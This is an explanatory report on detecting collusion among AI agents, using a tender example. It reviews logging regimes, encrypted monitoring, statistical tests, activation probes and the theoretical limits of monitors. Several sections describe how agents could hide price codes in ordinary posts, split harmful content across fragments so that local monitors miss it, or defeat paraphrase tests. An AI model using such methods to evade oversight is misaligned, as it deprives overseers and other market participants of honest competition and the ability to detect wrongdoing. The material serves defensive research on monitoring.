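| November 2026 | Proposes to run the CAT itself, with money from Congress |

The SEC's November proposal (2026) would keep the reporting duties substantially the same. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* explains that it would also replace the error ceilings with a requirement that each firm correct its data and maintain written procedures for doing so.

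Removing names did not end the privacy dispute. FindKnowDo's *SEC Issues Concept Release to Review CAT and Trade Data Collection* quotes SEC commissioner Hester Peirce on people's right to "participate in the market unwatched absent suspicion of wrongdoing." Her objection applies to any collector that gathers everyone's records in case some matter later. FINRA (2026), by contrast, calls the CAT's role essential, although FINRA oversees the organisation that runs it. The CAT's data has been used against alleged front-running, which means profiting by trading ahead of someone else's order. CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool* reports that the SEC has cited the data in prosecuting an alleged $47 million scheme of this kind.

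### How far the comparison goes

The CAT is good evidence that competitors' records can be joined daily and at enormous scale if the law obliges everyone to report and one body sets the format. But the system took twelve years to complete and cost several times the original estimate.

AI agents would be harder to cover because their messages can contain anything, while an order has a price, a quantity and a few permitted next steps. An operator can also copy or rename an agent in seconds, whereas brokers and exchanges are registered and answer to a regulator. Agent records that include prompts are much longer than order records, so they would probably cost far more than 88 cents per million events.

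More importantly, the CAT collects orders but not conversations. A collector with the same scope would receive C's bid and the closing of the tender, which is enough to check the deadline rule, but it would receive no record of the file on D. To check the independence rule, it would also need records from D and from every other service that agents could use to share a price. B and C could then move to a service that does not report to the collector.

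### Disclosure after an incident

US regulators can also request records from firms. Brokers used to fill in questionnaires on blue paper, and since the late 1980s they have answered in a standard electronic format, still called "electronic blue sheets". The SEC notes that regulators still rely on such sources partly because the CAT no longer holds personal details. A collector for AI agents could likewise keep coded identities in the shared database, and operators could supply the real ones on request.

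This arrangement exposes far less about innocent parties. In the tender case, an investigator could ask B, C and D only for records about `quote.txt` and the two bids, and promise not to show either supplier the other's answers. Some of the companies involved in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face likewise disclosed records afterwards. But this only works if someone suspects collusion before the logs expire, and C's download looks suspicious only to someone who already knows about B's file.

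### Matching identifiers in private

Encrypted methods are designed to answer questions about logs without anyone handing one over. The simplest task is checking whether two logs mention the same file. B and C could exchange file hashes, but a hash can reveal a file's contents when there are few possibilities. Suppose B's file is a standard form on which only the price varies, in whole dollars from $1 to $10,000. C could fill in the form with every possible price, hash all 10,000 versions, and see which hash matches B's.

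Private set intersection avoids this. In one common version, B and C choose secret numbers β and γ and agree on a function H that turns each file hash into an element of a suitable mathematical group:

1. For each of its file hashes x, B sends C the value H(x)^β.
2. C raises each value to the power γ, which gives H(x)^(βγ).
3. C sends B the value H(y)^γ for each of its own hashes y, and B raises these to the power β.
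4. An investigator receives both final lists and looks for equal values.

Identical files produce identical values because the order of the two exponents does not matter, and different files almost never produce the same value. C cannot test guesses against H(x)^β because it does not know β. The investigator sees only how many files match.

C could still cheat by adding all 10,000 completed forms to its own list. If the investigator reported a match, C would know that one of its guesses was right, and further rounds with shorter lists would reveal which one. Requiring D's signed receipt with every entry would stop this. Colluders are more likely to cheat by leaving the file out, so it makes sense to match each supplier's list against D's rather than only against the other supplier's.

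Checking the independence rule also requires a computation on the order of events, because a match does not show that C had the file before it bid.

### Monitoring a rule on encrypted events

*Oblivious Online Monitoring for Safety LTL Specification via Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Banno, Matsuoka and colleagues, 2022) shows how a monitor can check temporal rules on data it cannot read. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted values and produce an encrypted result. Only the data's owner has the key, and the monitor does not have to reveal the rule to the owner.

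The monitor converts the rule into an automaton. For every state, it computes the results for both possible values of the next encrypted bit, then uses an encrypted selection to keep the right one without learning which it is. After the last event, the monitor returns an encrypted verdict, and the owner decrypts it. Each operation adds random noise to the encrypted values, so the monitor must periodically run a slow cleaning step to keep the result readable.

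The basic algorithm reads events from last to first, which suits a tender that has closed but not live monitoring. Banno and colleagues therefore built two versions that read forwards. One, called Reverse, turns the automaton around, and the other, called Block, handles a few events at a time. They tested both on simulated blood sugar readings taken once a minute:

| Rule | States in the automaton | Reverse, per reading | Block, per reading |
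|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest automaton | 21 | 2.2 milliseconds | 173 milliseconds |
| Largest automaton | 11,126 | 23.6 seconds | 182 milliseconds |

Reversing the largest automaton increased it to 2.9 million states, which explains the slow result. Monitoring kept up with one reading a minute in every completed test, but Reverse ran out of memory on another rule. *Oblivious Monitoring for Discrete-Time STL via Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2024) extends the approach to signal temporal logic, using one encryption scheme for the numerical readings and another for the verdicts.

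These methods don't suit an investigation because only the data's owner can decrypt the result. C would learn whether it had broken the rule, and M would have to take C's word for it. *Privacy-Preserving Runtime Verification* (Henzinger, Karimi and Thejaswini, 2025) describes a method that lets the monitor learn whether the rule held and nothing else. It uses garbled circuits, which are encrypted versions of a program's logic. Karimi and colleagues report that this takes at least 18 seconds per round of monitoring at a standard security level, and several minutes for more complex rules.

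Karimi and colleagues' own method is much faster because it divides the monitor among several computers and gives each a share of the data that is meaningless on its own. To share the number 200, the owner might pick 31 and 90 at random and send 79 as the third share, which brings the total to 200. Sums are modulo 256, so any two shares reveal nothing about the total. In each round, the computers update the rule's state using only shares, then combine their results to reveal one bit showing whether a violation occurred. The process stops at the first violation.

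With three monitoring computers, a round took 0.06 to 1.3 seconds. Checking a rule that nobody may lock or unlock the same lock twice in a row took 0.16 seconds for 100 locks and 1.27 seconds for 1,000. On the blood sugar rule, though, the method only matched the faster of Banno and colleagues' two algorithms. These speeds also depend on the assumption that no two of the three computers pool their data. The paper describes protection that holds as long as one computer is honest, but the tests did not use that setting.

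### The tender with B's and C's logs encrypted

Suppose D and M open their logs but B and C do not. The deadline rule is unaffected, because M's log is enough. For the independence rule, D can show that B's account wrote `quote.txt` and that C's account later downloaded it. The encrypted logs have to supply the rest:

violation = (b1 < b2) ∧ (hash at b2 = hash at d1) ∧ (hash at d2 = hash at c1) ∧ (c1 < c2)

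Here "<" compares positions within one supplier's log, so clock skew does not matter. The check needs two comparisons and two equality tests, far fewer than the rule for 1,000 locks. Karimi and colleagues prove their results for a single data owner, but each party to the tender could in principle send shares of its own records to the same three computers.

The check could not tell whether the file was a harmless public price list, unless the file gave its price in a fixed field that the computers could compare with B's bid. It also could not tell whether the file changed C's bid.

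Encryption also does not make a log true. Karimi and colleagues assume that everyone follows the protocol. Banno and colleagues allow for a dishonest owner, but only one that tries to discover the secret rule. If C removes its download from its log before encrypting it, the result is "no violation". To prevent this, the computation would also have to check each entry against a signed receipt or a hash that C had published earlier, which would increase the running time.

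A verdict of "violated" reveals that all four conditions are true, including that B had fixed its price before it wrote the file. Even "no violation" can help a rival. If C knows that it downloaded B's file before bidding, and everyone's records are accurate, C can infer that B had not yet fixed its price when it wrote the file, so the file was at most a draft. The verdict should therefore go only to M, at least until M has awarded the contract.

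Repeated checks can reveal B's exact bid. An investigator who could choose the rules freely might ask whether the bid was below 512, then, depending on the answer, below 256 or 768, and so on. Ten yes-or-no verdicts are enough to find one price among 1,024. Several of these methods can hide the rule from the data's owner, which would make such questions hard to notice. For a tender, M should publish the rules beforehand and limit how often anyone can run them.

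A verdict of "violated" alone is also poor evidence for an accusation, because B and C cannot see which match or credential produced it and so cannot point out a mistake. The tender terms could require both suppliers to show an outside investigator the entries behind such a verdict. Here those entries are four records (b1, b2, c1 and c2), and the rest of the suppliers' logs can stay encrypted.

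## Statistical tests for coordination between agents

The checks so far detect rule violations, such as a forbidden chain of messages. But B and C might coordinate without breaking any rules. Suppose they compete in a new tender every month and never open each other's files, yet tend to bid high in the same months. Then the only evidence of coordination is the dependence between their bids.

### Measuring dependence

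Mutual information measures how much one supplier's bid reveals about the other's:

I(B; C) = Σ P(b, c) · log₂[P(b, c) / (P(b) · P(c))]

The sum covers every combination of bids b and c. For independent suppliers, P(b, c) = P(b) · P(c), so every logarithm is zero and so is the total. Suppose 20 tenders turn out like this:

| | C bids high | C bids low |
|---|---|---|
| B bids high | 8 | 2 |
| B bids low | 2 | 8 |

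Each supplier bids high half the time, so two suppliers bidding independently would both bid high in about 25% of tenders. B and C both bid high in 40%. The mutual information between their bids is 0.28 bits, out of a maximum of 1 bit for suppliers whose bids always match or always differ.

Even independent suppliers' bids usually have some mutual information, because 20 tenders seldom divide evenly. A permutation test shows how large a value chance would produce. The investigator leaves B's bids in place, shuffles C's bids among the 20 tenders, and recalculates the mutual information. There are 184,756 ways to arrange C's ten high and ten low bids, and 4,252 of them give at least the observed 0.28 bits. That share, 2.3%, is the p-value. With more data, a few thousand random shuffles give a good estimate of it.

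In half of those 4,252 arrangements, the suppliers mostly bid in opposite directions. Counting these makes sense because colluding suppliers may take turns submitting the low bid. But mutual information does not detect the simplest cartel, in which B and C both bid 940 every time, because neither bid varies and the mutual information is therefore zero.

### Costs and models in common

The shuffle is a valid baseline only if honest suppliers' bids are unrelated, but a shared cost shock also makes bids move together. Suppose materials are expensive in half of all tenders, and each supplier, acting alone, bids high in 90% of those tenders and 10% of the others. Their bids then match in 82% of tenders and have a mutual information of 0.32 bits, so these honest suppliers look more dependent than B and C do in the table.

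One remedy is to shuffle C's bids only among tenders with the same cost level. Suppose ten of the 20 tenders had high costs, and in those ten both suppliers bid high eight times, B alone bid low once and C alone bid low once. The ten low-cost tenders have the same counts with high and low bids swapped. Shuffling C's bids within the high-cost tenders either leaves the counts unchanged or puts C's one low bid in the same tender as B's, which increases the apparent dependence. The same reasoning applies to the low-cost tenders. Every shuffle therefore shows at least as much dependence as the real bids, so the p-value rises from 2.3% to 100% and the test finds no dependence beyond what the costs explain.

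Shared models are harder to correct for. Two agents running on the same model may respond alike to the same tender document. Grouping tenders by document does not help, because each tender has its own document, so each group would contain only one tender and there would be nothing to shuffle. An investigator could compare B and C with other suppliers that use the same model. If bids from pairs with no known connection are just as dependent, the model is a more likely explanation than collusion. The suppliers could also rerun both agents on old tender documents, with neither agent having access to anything from the other, to see whether the bids still match.

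Even after both corrections, a low p-value could still come from a common consultant or a shared source of market data.

### Testing after every tender

M may not want to wait for 20 tenders. However, if it runs an ordinary test with a 5% false alarm rate every month, the chance of at least one false alarm soon rises well above 5%. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, explain a way around this based on betting:

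1. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1.
2. After each tender, it multiplies its wealth by a factor that depends on the result. If nobody is colluding, this factor must average 1 or less.
3. It raises an alarm if its wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable false alarm rate.

A theorem called Ville's inequality guarantees that honest suppliers trigger an alarm with probability at most α, no matter how long the monitoring continues.

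For suppliers who should match half the time, M could multiply its wealth by 1.6 after each match and by 0.4 after each mismatch, so the expected multiplier is 1. The 16 matches and four mismatches in the table give 1.6¹⁶ × 0.4⁴, or about 47. That exceeds the threshold of 20 for a 5% false alarm rate but not the threshold of 100 for a 1% rate.

The guarantee depends on a correct description of honest behaviour. With the shared cost shock above, honest suppliers match 82% of the time and the factor averages 1.38, so their wealth keeps growing and eventually triggers a false alarm.

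Tailor's *Audit the Whisper* (2025) also uses a sequential test. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* reports that Tailor's method combines several tests on agents' text over repeated runs with the same groups, and that its evaluation does not include agents that were told to collude but refused. The method needs no access to the models, so a platform that carries agents' messages could run it alone. In the tender, though, M receives only bids, and the messages are in the suppliers' and D's logs.

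### Comparing actions with the best joint result

An auditor who has both messages and actions can check whether private conversations changed what the agents did. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does this for teams of agents that are supposed to maximise a joint score. The tasks are dividing software tickets, scheduling meetings, and moving patients and supplies between hospital departments.

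The team's regret is the gap between its score and the best score it could have achieved. An agent's regret is the extra reward it could have earned by changing only its own action. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the suspected colluders. If two suspected colluders each have a regret of 1 and the other agents average 3, the coalition advantage is 2.

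In the main experiment, the researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel without hinting that they should collude. The control runs had the same tasks and prompts but no private channel. GPT-5.4 also rated the conversations for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

Across 19 models, with ten random starting points each, the private channel raised the conversation rating by 0.51 on average (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). It raised the coalition advantage by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel may have had no effect on actions. According to the paper's abstract, most models show a propensity to collude in this test. For actions, the evidence is that 11 of 19 models had a higher coalition advantage than in the control runs, which is about the number expected by chance.

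The researchers then ran GPT-4.1-mini from 50 starting points and found a significant increase of 2.18 (0.07 to 4.30). They had picked this model because its first result was high, and they describe the finding as exploratory. Agents that talk about colluding evidently do not always do it, so a monitor based only on conversations could flag agents that did no harm.

The conversation ratings are also imprecise. Three people rated 36 of the same transcripts. The model's ranking correlated with theirs at 0.67 on whether collusion occurred, but at only 0.37 and 0.42 on two more specific questions about influencing other agents.

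An auditor who checks only the team's total score can also miss collusion. In the hospital task, the researchers told some coalitions to benefit themselves without lowering the total. Coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies usually gained an advantage, while the team's regret stayed at its normal level. An auditor can detect this by calculating the coalition advantage, but must first know who is in the coalition.

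A company that runs a whole team of agents could use this method. It would be much harder for separate operators to use, because it requires the reward each agent received and the reward it would have received from every alternative action. M, for example, has the suppliers' bids but not their costs. Competing suppliers also have no joint score to maximise, so M would need a different benchmark, such as the price under honest competition.

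### Replaying a partner's prompts

A message containing a well-hidden code can look exactly like ordinary text, so it may help to study how the recipient reacts. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, proposes a test based on rewording. If the wording of a message carries a code, rewording the message without changing its meaning should change how the intended partner acts, but not how an outsider who doesn't know the code acts.

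The test, called PoPLi, works on logs after the event:

1. Take a prompt that the partner received, and paraphrase the suspicious message in it.
2. Run the partner's model several times on the original prompt and several times on the edited one.
3. Measure how much the distribution of actions changes, using the total variation distance, ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|. If the partner holds its price in all five original runs but in only one of five edited runs, and lowers it in the other four, the distance is 0.8.
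4. Subtract the distance between two sets of runs on the original prompt, because a model's actions vary even when nothing changes.
5. Do the same for an outsider, which is a fresh copy of the partner's model without the partner's private instructions, memory and notes.
6. Subtract the outsider's result from the partner's, and average over many messages.

Denamganaï tested this in a simulated market with three sellers and three buyers, all running on DeepSeek v4-flash. In some markets, two sellers shared a code in which a message starting with S meant "hold your price" and one starting with L meant "lower your price". The speaker's messages were scripted so that their literal meaning was unrelated to the first letter. Each condition had ten markets, and the test replayed 40 messages per condition.

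The table compares PoPLi with Claude Haiku 5.5, a monitor that read every seller's messages. The last two rows come from the same ten markets, so they share one count.

| Market | PoPLi (95% interval) | Markets the monitor flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.015 (−0.086 to 0.042) | 9 of 10 |
| Shared reward, neutral messages | −0.012 (−0.126 to 0.095) | 10 of 10 |
| Shared reward, openly stated intention | −0.100 (−0.224 to 0.000) | 10 of 10 |
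| Code | 0.590 (0.411 to 0.748) | 6 of 10 |
| Code, and a stated intention that agrees with it | 0.480 (0.317 to 0.640) | 9 of 10 |
| Code, and a stated intention that contradicts it | 0.525 (0.298 to 0.737) | 9 of 10 |

PoPLi separated the markets with a code from those without one. The monitor flagged none of the 50 markets when it read only the speaker's messages, but it flagged nearly all of them when it read everyone's, because the unscripted sellers talked openly about minimum prices. Denamganaï counts the nine flags in the first row as false alarms, but competitors who discuss minimum prices may well deserve some suspicion.

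A PoPLi of zero would mean little if the outsider ignored all messages, so Denamganaï measured how much each listener's actions depended on which message it received. For the outsider in the markets with stated intentions, the result was 0.052 (0.003 to 0.104), so it did react, but only slightly. On average, this measure cannot exceed √(I/2), where I is the mutual information between message and action in nats, so a positive value requires some dependence between the two.

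The test misses codes carried by meaning, such as an agreement that mentioning the weather means "bid high", because a paraphrase still mentions the weather. It also edits only the latest message, so it could miss a convention set up by earlier messages. It could also miss one that both agents learned in training, since the outsider has the same model. Denamganaï assumed that the colluders did not know about the test. Colluders who knew could authenticate their messages and ignore altered ones.

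PoPLi requires C's logged prompts and the ability to run C's model, but not access to the model's internals or synchronised clocks. Separate operators could therefore use it if C's deployer supplied the prompts and marked which parts were private, and if the same version of the model was still available.

However, it would not detect the original violation in the tender. B's file states a price plainly, and a good paraphrase would keep that price. C and an outsider would therefore react to both versions the same way, so PoPLi would be near zero even if C had based its bid on the file. Rerunning C with a different price in the file is a better test of whether it did.

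### Reading the models' activations

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing text. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise some property from these numbers, and it may detect collusion that never appears in the agents' messages. Rose and colleagues built a benchmark called NARCBench to test this idea. It has three parts:

| Part | Task | Size |
|---|---|---|
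| Core | Four agents discuss a decision and vote, while two of them may secretly push for one option | 50 scenarios, 100 runs |
| Transfer | Six other kinds of task, such as sabotaging a code review or manipulating a share price | 72 runs |
| Stego | Blackjack, where one agent hides the card count in table talk and another uses it to size bets | 40 runs |

Every scenario has a colluding version and an honest one. In the colluding version, the researchers tell some agents to collude and let them plan in a private channel first.

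The probe scores each agent, and a second step combines those scores into one score for the group. The simplest rule takes the highest score. Another, called Deception Split, subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. With scores of 2.1, 1.9, 0.2 and −0.2, the first rule gives 2.1 and the second gives 2.0. The highest score works well when one agent scores far above the rest, and averages work better when several agents score slightly higher than the others. Rose and colleagues found no rule that was best across their models and tasks, and they know of none that is best in every case.

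They report results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On each of four open-weight models, the best method trained on the committee task scored 0.99 to 1.00 on blackjack. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and a few examples of collusion from the committee task, caught 11 of the 20 colluding runs.

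These results are impressive, but the best method was chosen only after seeing the scores, and an operator facing a new kind of task would not know which one to pick. The probes also transferred only partly to tasks where agents began colluding without instructions. They are therefore weaker in the cases where they would be most useful, such as one task where the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 colluding episodes.

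Only someone who can run a model's weights can read its activations, so outside investigators could not run a probe on a closed model. If B and C use models from different developers, each developer would have to run its own probe and share the scores. Deception Split compares scores between agents, so the developers would also have to put their scores on a common scale. A detector proposed in August 2026 is meant for separate operators, but its reported results are placeholders.

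### Instructions, decisions and outcomes

In NARCBench, the researchers had told every colluder, but no honest agent, to collude. A probe could therefore score well by recognising the instruction, whether or not the agent followed it. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (November 2026) tested this with the same 50 committee scenarios and a second task in which agents review code. Most of the agents ran on Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open-weight model.

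The study identifies three pitfalls in earlier evaluations. It also added several kinds of honest agent that resemble colluders. Some coordinated in a private channel for a legitimate reason. Others received the full instruction to collude, along with a note that they had decided not to, and then refused in the private channel. The committee task had 1,000 collusion attempts, 412 of them successful, and 1,900 honest episodes.

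NARCBench scores committee runs after the vote, which makes successful collusion easy to detect. Every successful attempt includes votes for the colluders' option, so a rule that checks only for those votes gets an AUROC of 0.990. The rule doesn't use the conversations, and it can't detect collusion before the vote.

**The probe detects the instruction.** A probe trained with NARCBench's method could not tell colluders from agents that had refused to collude (AUROC 0.46), and it barely distinguished them from honest agents that coordinated privately (0.60). The study also tested a reimplementation of AcMAS, a published detector of unusual activations, which flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 76% of honest coordinators, compared with 19% of agents with no special instructions.

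**The public conversation contains little evidence.** In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the chosen option in public before the vote. A classifier given exactly what every agent had argued for in each round detected only 5% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate. A probe that beats a text monitor here may simply be using information that the text lacks.

The next table shows how AUROC changes when the comparison is fairer.

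| Detector | Easier comparison | Harder comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Language models reading the conversation | 0.97, after the vote | 0.67, before the vote |
| AcMAS, rebuilt | 0.930, colluders against ordinary agents | 0.568, colluders against refusers |
| Message length, speaking order, message count and group size | 0.883, colluders against ordinary agents | 0.542, colluders against refusers |
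| The study's best probe | 1.00, colluders against refusers | 0.61, the same agents with the instruction removed |

The researchers trained their best probe with refusers and honest coordinators among the negative examples. Before the vote, it caught 86% of collusion attempts at a 1% false alarm rate. But when they removed the instruction to collude and the private messages from the agents' prompts and scored the same replies again, the probe barely separated colluders from refusers. It also flagged 59% of cases in which agents had the instruction but never acted on it.

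Removing text makes the probe's inputs differ from those it was trained on, which could account for part of the drop. On the code task and two other models, the AUROC fell to between 0.746 and 0.797, so the instruction seems to provide most of the signal, but not all.

To look for the decision to collude, the researchers gave agents identical prompts and let them choose whether to join. A probe trained on those choices still separated colluders from refusers after the instruction was removed, with an AUROC of 0.73. It was weaker as a monitor, catching 45% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate, and more training examples did not help.

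In another test, the researchers trained a collusive goal into some agents, so that no prompt mentioned it. The best probe ranked these agents almost perfectly (0.995). But at the threshold that had given 1% false alarms on the main task, it also flagged 21% and 28% of runs in two honest comparison groups. On episodes from Shi and colleagues, in which agents colluded openly without instructions, the probe did no better than guessing, while a simple word-counting classifier reached 0.89.

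A probe that detects instructions could still help an investigator of the tender. An instruction to collude would be evidence against the supplier that wrote it, even if its agent refused, but it would not show that the agent's bid was collusive. The best evidence of the instruction would be the prompt itself, if C's deployer or the model's developer had kept it.

### How many alarms are right

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when collusion is rare. Suppose one in 1,000 groups of agents colludes, and a detector catches 90% of colluding groups and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Among 100,000 groups, 100 collude, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest groups, so 90 of its 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, identify real collusion.

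The same calculation with results from *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* gives:

| Probe | Attempts caught | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on instructed colluders | 86% | 1% | 8% |
| Trained on instructed colluders | 70% | 0.1% | 41% |
| Trained on agents' own choices | 45% | 1% | 4% |
| Trained on agents' own choices | 24% | 0.1% | 19% |

Lowering the false alarm rate improves these shares far more than catching more colluders. But the rate measured in a test may not hold in other settings. When the researchers moved the first probe between the committee and code tasks, a threshold set for 1% false alarms produced false alarm rates of 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other. With 90% detection and 4% false alarms, only about 2% of alarms would be correct.

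Testing every pair of agents for collusion can produce many false alarms because there are so many pairs. Among 1,000 agents, there are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. A test that wrongly flags one honest pair in 1,000 would produce about 500 false alarms. If five pairs were really colluding and the test caught them all, an investigator would have to find them among roughly 505 flagged pairs. The number of possible groups grows even faster with the number of agents. Ten agents can form 1,013 groups of two or more.

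To keep the chance of any false alarm among 499,500 pairs below 5%, a pair can be flagged only if its p-value is below about one in ten million. The permutation test can't reach that threshold with 20 tenders, because even if B's and C's bids matched every time, the p-value would be 2/184,756, or about one in 92,000. With high and low bids split evenly, reaching it would take 28 perfectly matched tenders, which is more than two years of monthly data.

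M can reduce the burden by testing only suppliers that regularly compete with each other. Twenty such suppliers form 190 pairs, so a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 would produce a false alarm in about one in five searches. Adding a second test also helps if its errors are independent of the first test's errors. In the example where 8% of alarms were correct, such a test with the same accuracy would raise that share to 89%. But two tests on the same bids would probably fail together, since one cost shock could trigger both.

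A better second check is to join the flagged suppliers' logs and look for a recorded path between them, such as a file transfer, which a cost shock would not create. Most operators may delete their logs long before 28 tenders have passed, so M could ask B, C and D to keep theirs after even a weak early alarm.

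## Coordination that the available logs cannot reveal

Some coordination leaves the same records as honest work, so no monitor can detect it from those records, however good its algorithm is. Keeping logs for longer helps only if honest and colluding suppliers would leave different records.

### Two histories with the same view

Suppose M has a public notice board where each supplier must confirm that it has read the tender documents. M permits these posts, so the independence rule exempts them. B writes either "Confirmed" or "Received". An honest B picks one at random each time. A colluding B writes "Confirmed" if its price is above 900 and "Received" otherwise, and C knows the code. If B's price is above 900 in a random half of all tenders, each word appears half the time whether or not B is honest.

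Because a monitor's output depends only on what it reads, a monitor that reads only the board will flag B exactly as often when B colludes as when B is honest. It therefore cannot detect this code without sometimes flagging honest suppliers.

*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a monitor with far more knowledge, one that knows the exact distribution of honest messages and which attacks to suspect, and can watch what the receiver does. That monitor still does no better than chance if the colluding messages follow the honest distribution and the receiver responds to each message in the same way whether or not the agents are colluding. C might not meet the second condition. An honest C would ignore B's choice of word, so a colluding C's bids could reveal the code by depending on it.

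The monitor lacks a trusted record of the private information behind each message. In the tender, M eventually gets one because B's bid reveals its price, and after enough tenders M could see that B's choice of word correlates with its price. But Pandey and colleagues point out that a sender and receiver who share a secret key can hide even this pattern. If B and C had secretly agreed on a random set of tenders in which the two words swap meanings, B's words would look random even when compared with its prices.

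The colluders also have to match the honest distribution over the whole series of posts, not just in each post. If B's price stayed above 900 for a year, B would write "Confirmed" twelve times in a row. An honest B would do that in only one year out of 4,096, on average.

### When the views differ slightly

Usually the two views are similar but not identical. The total variation distance between them, which PoPLi also applies to agents' actions, limits how well any monitor can tell them apart.

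Let H(v) be the probability of view v when the suppliers are honest and K(v) its probability when they collude. Let φ(v) be the probability that the monitor raises an alarm when it sees v. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the sum of φ(v)·K(v) over all views, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the sum of φ(v)·H(v), so:

TPR − FPR = Σ φ(v) · [K(v) − H(v)]

Views that are less likely under collusion contribute zero or less, so leaving them out cannot make the sum smaller. For the remaining views, φ(v) is at most 1. The difference is therefore at most the sum of K(v) − H(v) over the views that collusion makes more likely. This sum is the total variation distance δ, which equals ½ Σ |K(v) − H(v)| because both sets of probabilities add up to 1.

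If δ is 0.05 and the monitor raises false alarms in 5% of honest runs, it can detect at most 10% of colluding runs. It can reach 10% if some feature appears in 10% of colluding runs and 5% of honest ones, and it flags exactly the runs with that feature. Often the highest achievable detection rate is lower. Suppose the monitor sees only whether two bids match, which happens in 50% of honest tenders and 55% of collusive ones. The distance is again 0.05, but to keep false alarms at 5%, the monitor can do no better than flag a random tenth of the matches, which detects only 5.5% of collusive tenders.

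Even the 10% would be of little practical use. If one group in 1,000 colludes, only about one alarm in 500 would be right.

### Harm spread across agents

Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, apply this limit to attacks in which several agents each contribute a fragment and the harm appears only when another agent assembles them. They define two conditions, with x₁ to x_K as the fragments and v(x) as what the monitor sees of a fragment:

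- **Local benignness.** Every v(xᵢ) is harmless, but the assembled object C(x₁, …, x_K) is harmful.
- **ε-local indistinguishability.** At every position i, the total variation distance between the monitor's views of attack fragments and of ordinary ones is at most ε.

When both conditions hold, a monitor that checks one fragment at a time fails, because its detection rate for each fragment can exceed its false alarm rate by at most ε. Raising an alarm whenever any fragment looks suspicious helps little. For example, with three fragments, an ε of 0.05 and a 5% false alarm rate per fragment, the monitor catches at most 30% of attacks, and its overall false alarm rate can reach 15%.

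In tests on AgentDojo, the benchmark's own trained detector scored an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84 against attacks that were only split into fragments. When every fragment also looked ordinary, the score fell to about 0.50, which is no better than guessing, and joining the fragments into one long text did not raise it. A measure of whether the fragments fitted together into a single object separated attacks from harmless runs perfectly.

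The drop was smaller in Hu and Wang's main tests, where a simple statistical monitor still scored 0.60 on single fragments. By their bound, that implies a total variation distance of at least 0.10, so the fragments still held some evidence. But the monitor caught only 2–3% of attacks, even with a 10% false alarm rate.

Another monitor, trained only on harmless text, read the assembled text and scored 0.874, but it caught only 25% of attacks at a 5% false alarm rate. The test is weak evidence that a monitor needs the assembled text, because a different monitor that looked for program code in single fragments scored 1.00.

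The next table shows how many of 50 attacks each kind of monitor blocked in a harder test, with thresholds set for a 5% false alarm rate.

| What the monitor worked with | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|
| Single fragments | 0 |
| All fragments, still encoded | 0 |
| All fragments, after trying common decoding methods | 0 |
| All fragments, with a language model guessing at the hidden content | 6 |
| All fragments, with a trained detector | 10 |
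| The decoded program | 50 |

The wider views failed because they contained the harmful program in a form the monitors could not read. The successful monitor was given the type of encoding in advance, so its score is an upper limit on what to expect in practice. The language model flagged 76% of the attacks as suspicious, but also 34% of the harmless runs.

This failure is less final than the one on the notice board. The other monitors had the same fragments from which the program was decoded, so an investigator who learns the encoding a year later can still find the program if the logs survive. But if honest and colluding runs have the same distribution in the logs, no later discovery about how to read them will distinguish the two.

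An investigator who merges the logs of B, C and D may still not recognise a price in an unfamiliar form. Methods that look for code don't solve this. The monitor of code structure scored 0.406 on a harmful instruction in ordinary language, and Hu and Wang leave hidden messages of that kind as an open problem. The investigator also has to know which logs to merge. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* cites work by Makins and colleagues in which an attack split across model instances got past monitors that checked one instance at a time, unless the defender knew which instances belonged together.

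### How well a message can be hidden

Christian Cachin proposed measuring the security of hidden messages by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between ordinary messages and messages with hidden content. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023) gives the formula, with P for the ordinary distribution and Q for the other:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln[P(x) / Q(x)]

Divergence calculated with natural logarithms is in nats. Wang and Moulin explain in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* that a scheme is ε-secure if the divergence is below ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero.

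Pinsker's inequality connects this to the earlier bound by showing that the total variation distance is at most √(D/2). *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) notes that for independent messages that all follow the same distribution, the total divergence is the number of messages times the divergence of one message.

Suppose each message has a divergence of 10⁻⁶ nats. For 10,000 independent messages, the total is 0.01, so a monitor's advantage is at most √0.005, or about 0.07. With 5% false alarms, it can catch at most 12% of colluders. For a million messages, the limit on its advantage rises to 0.71, and from two million on, the bound no longer restricts the monitor. If the divergence per message is zero, the total stays zero and more messages don't help.

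For a long series of messages, the total divergence matters rather than the average. Cachin also proposed calling such a series perfectly secure if the divergence per message shrinks toward zero. Wang and Moulin object that the total can still grow without limit, in which case the monitor's errors eventually disappear. For example, 10,000 messages at 0.01 nats each add up to 100 nats.

When colluders cannot match the ordinary distribution of messages exactly, the amount they can hide grows only with the square root of the number of messages. This is because a message's divergence from that distribution grows roughly with the square of the amount hidden in it. Colluders who send 100 times as many messages must hide a tenth as much in each to keep the total divergence the same, so they can hide only ten times as much in total.

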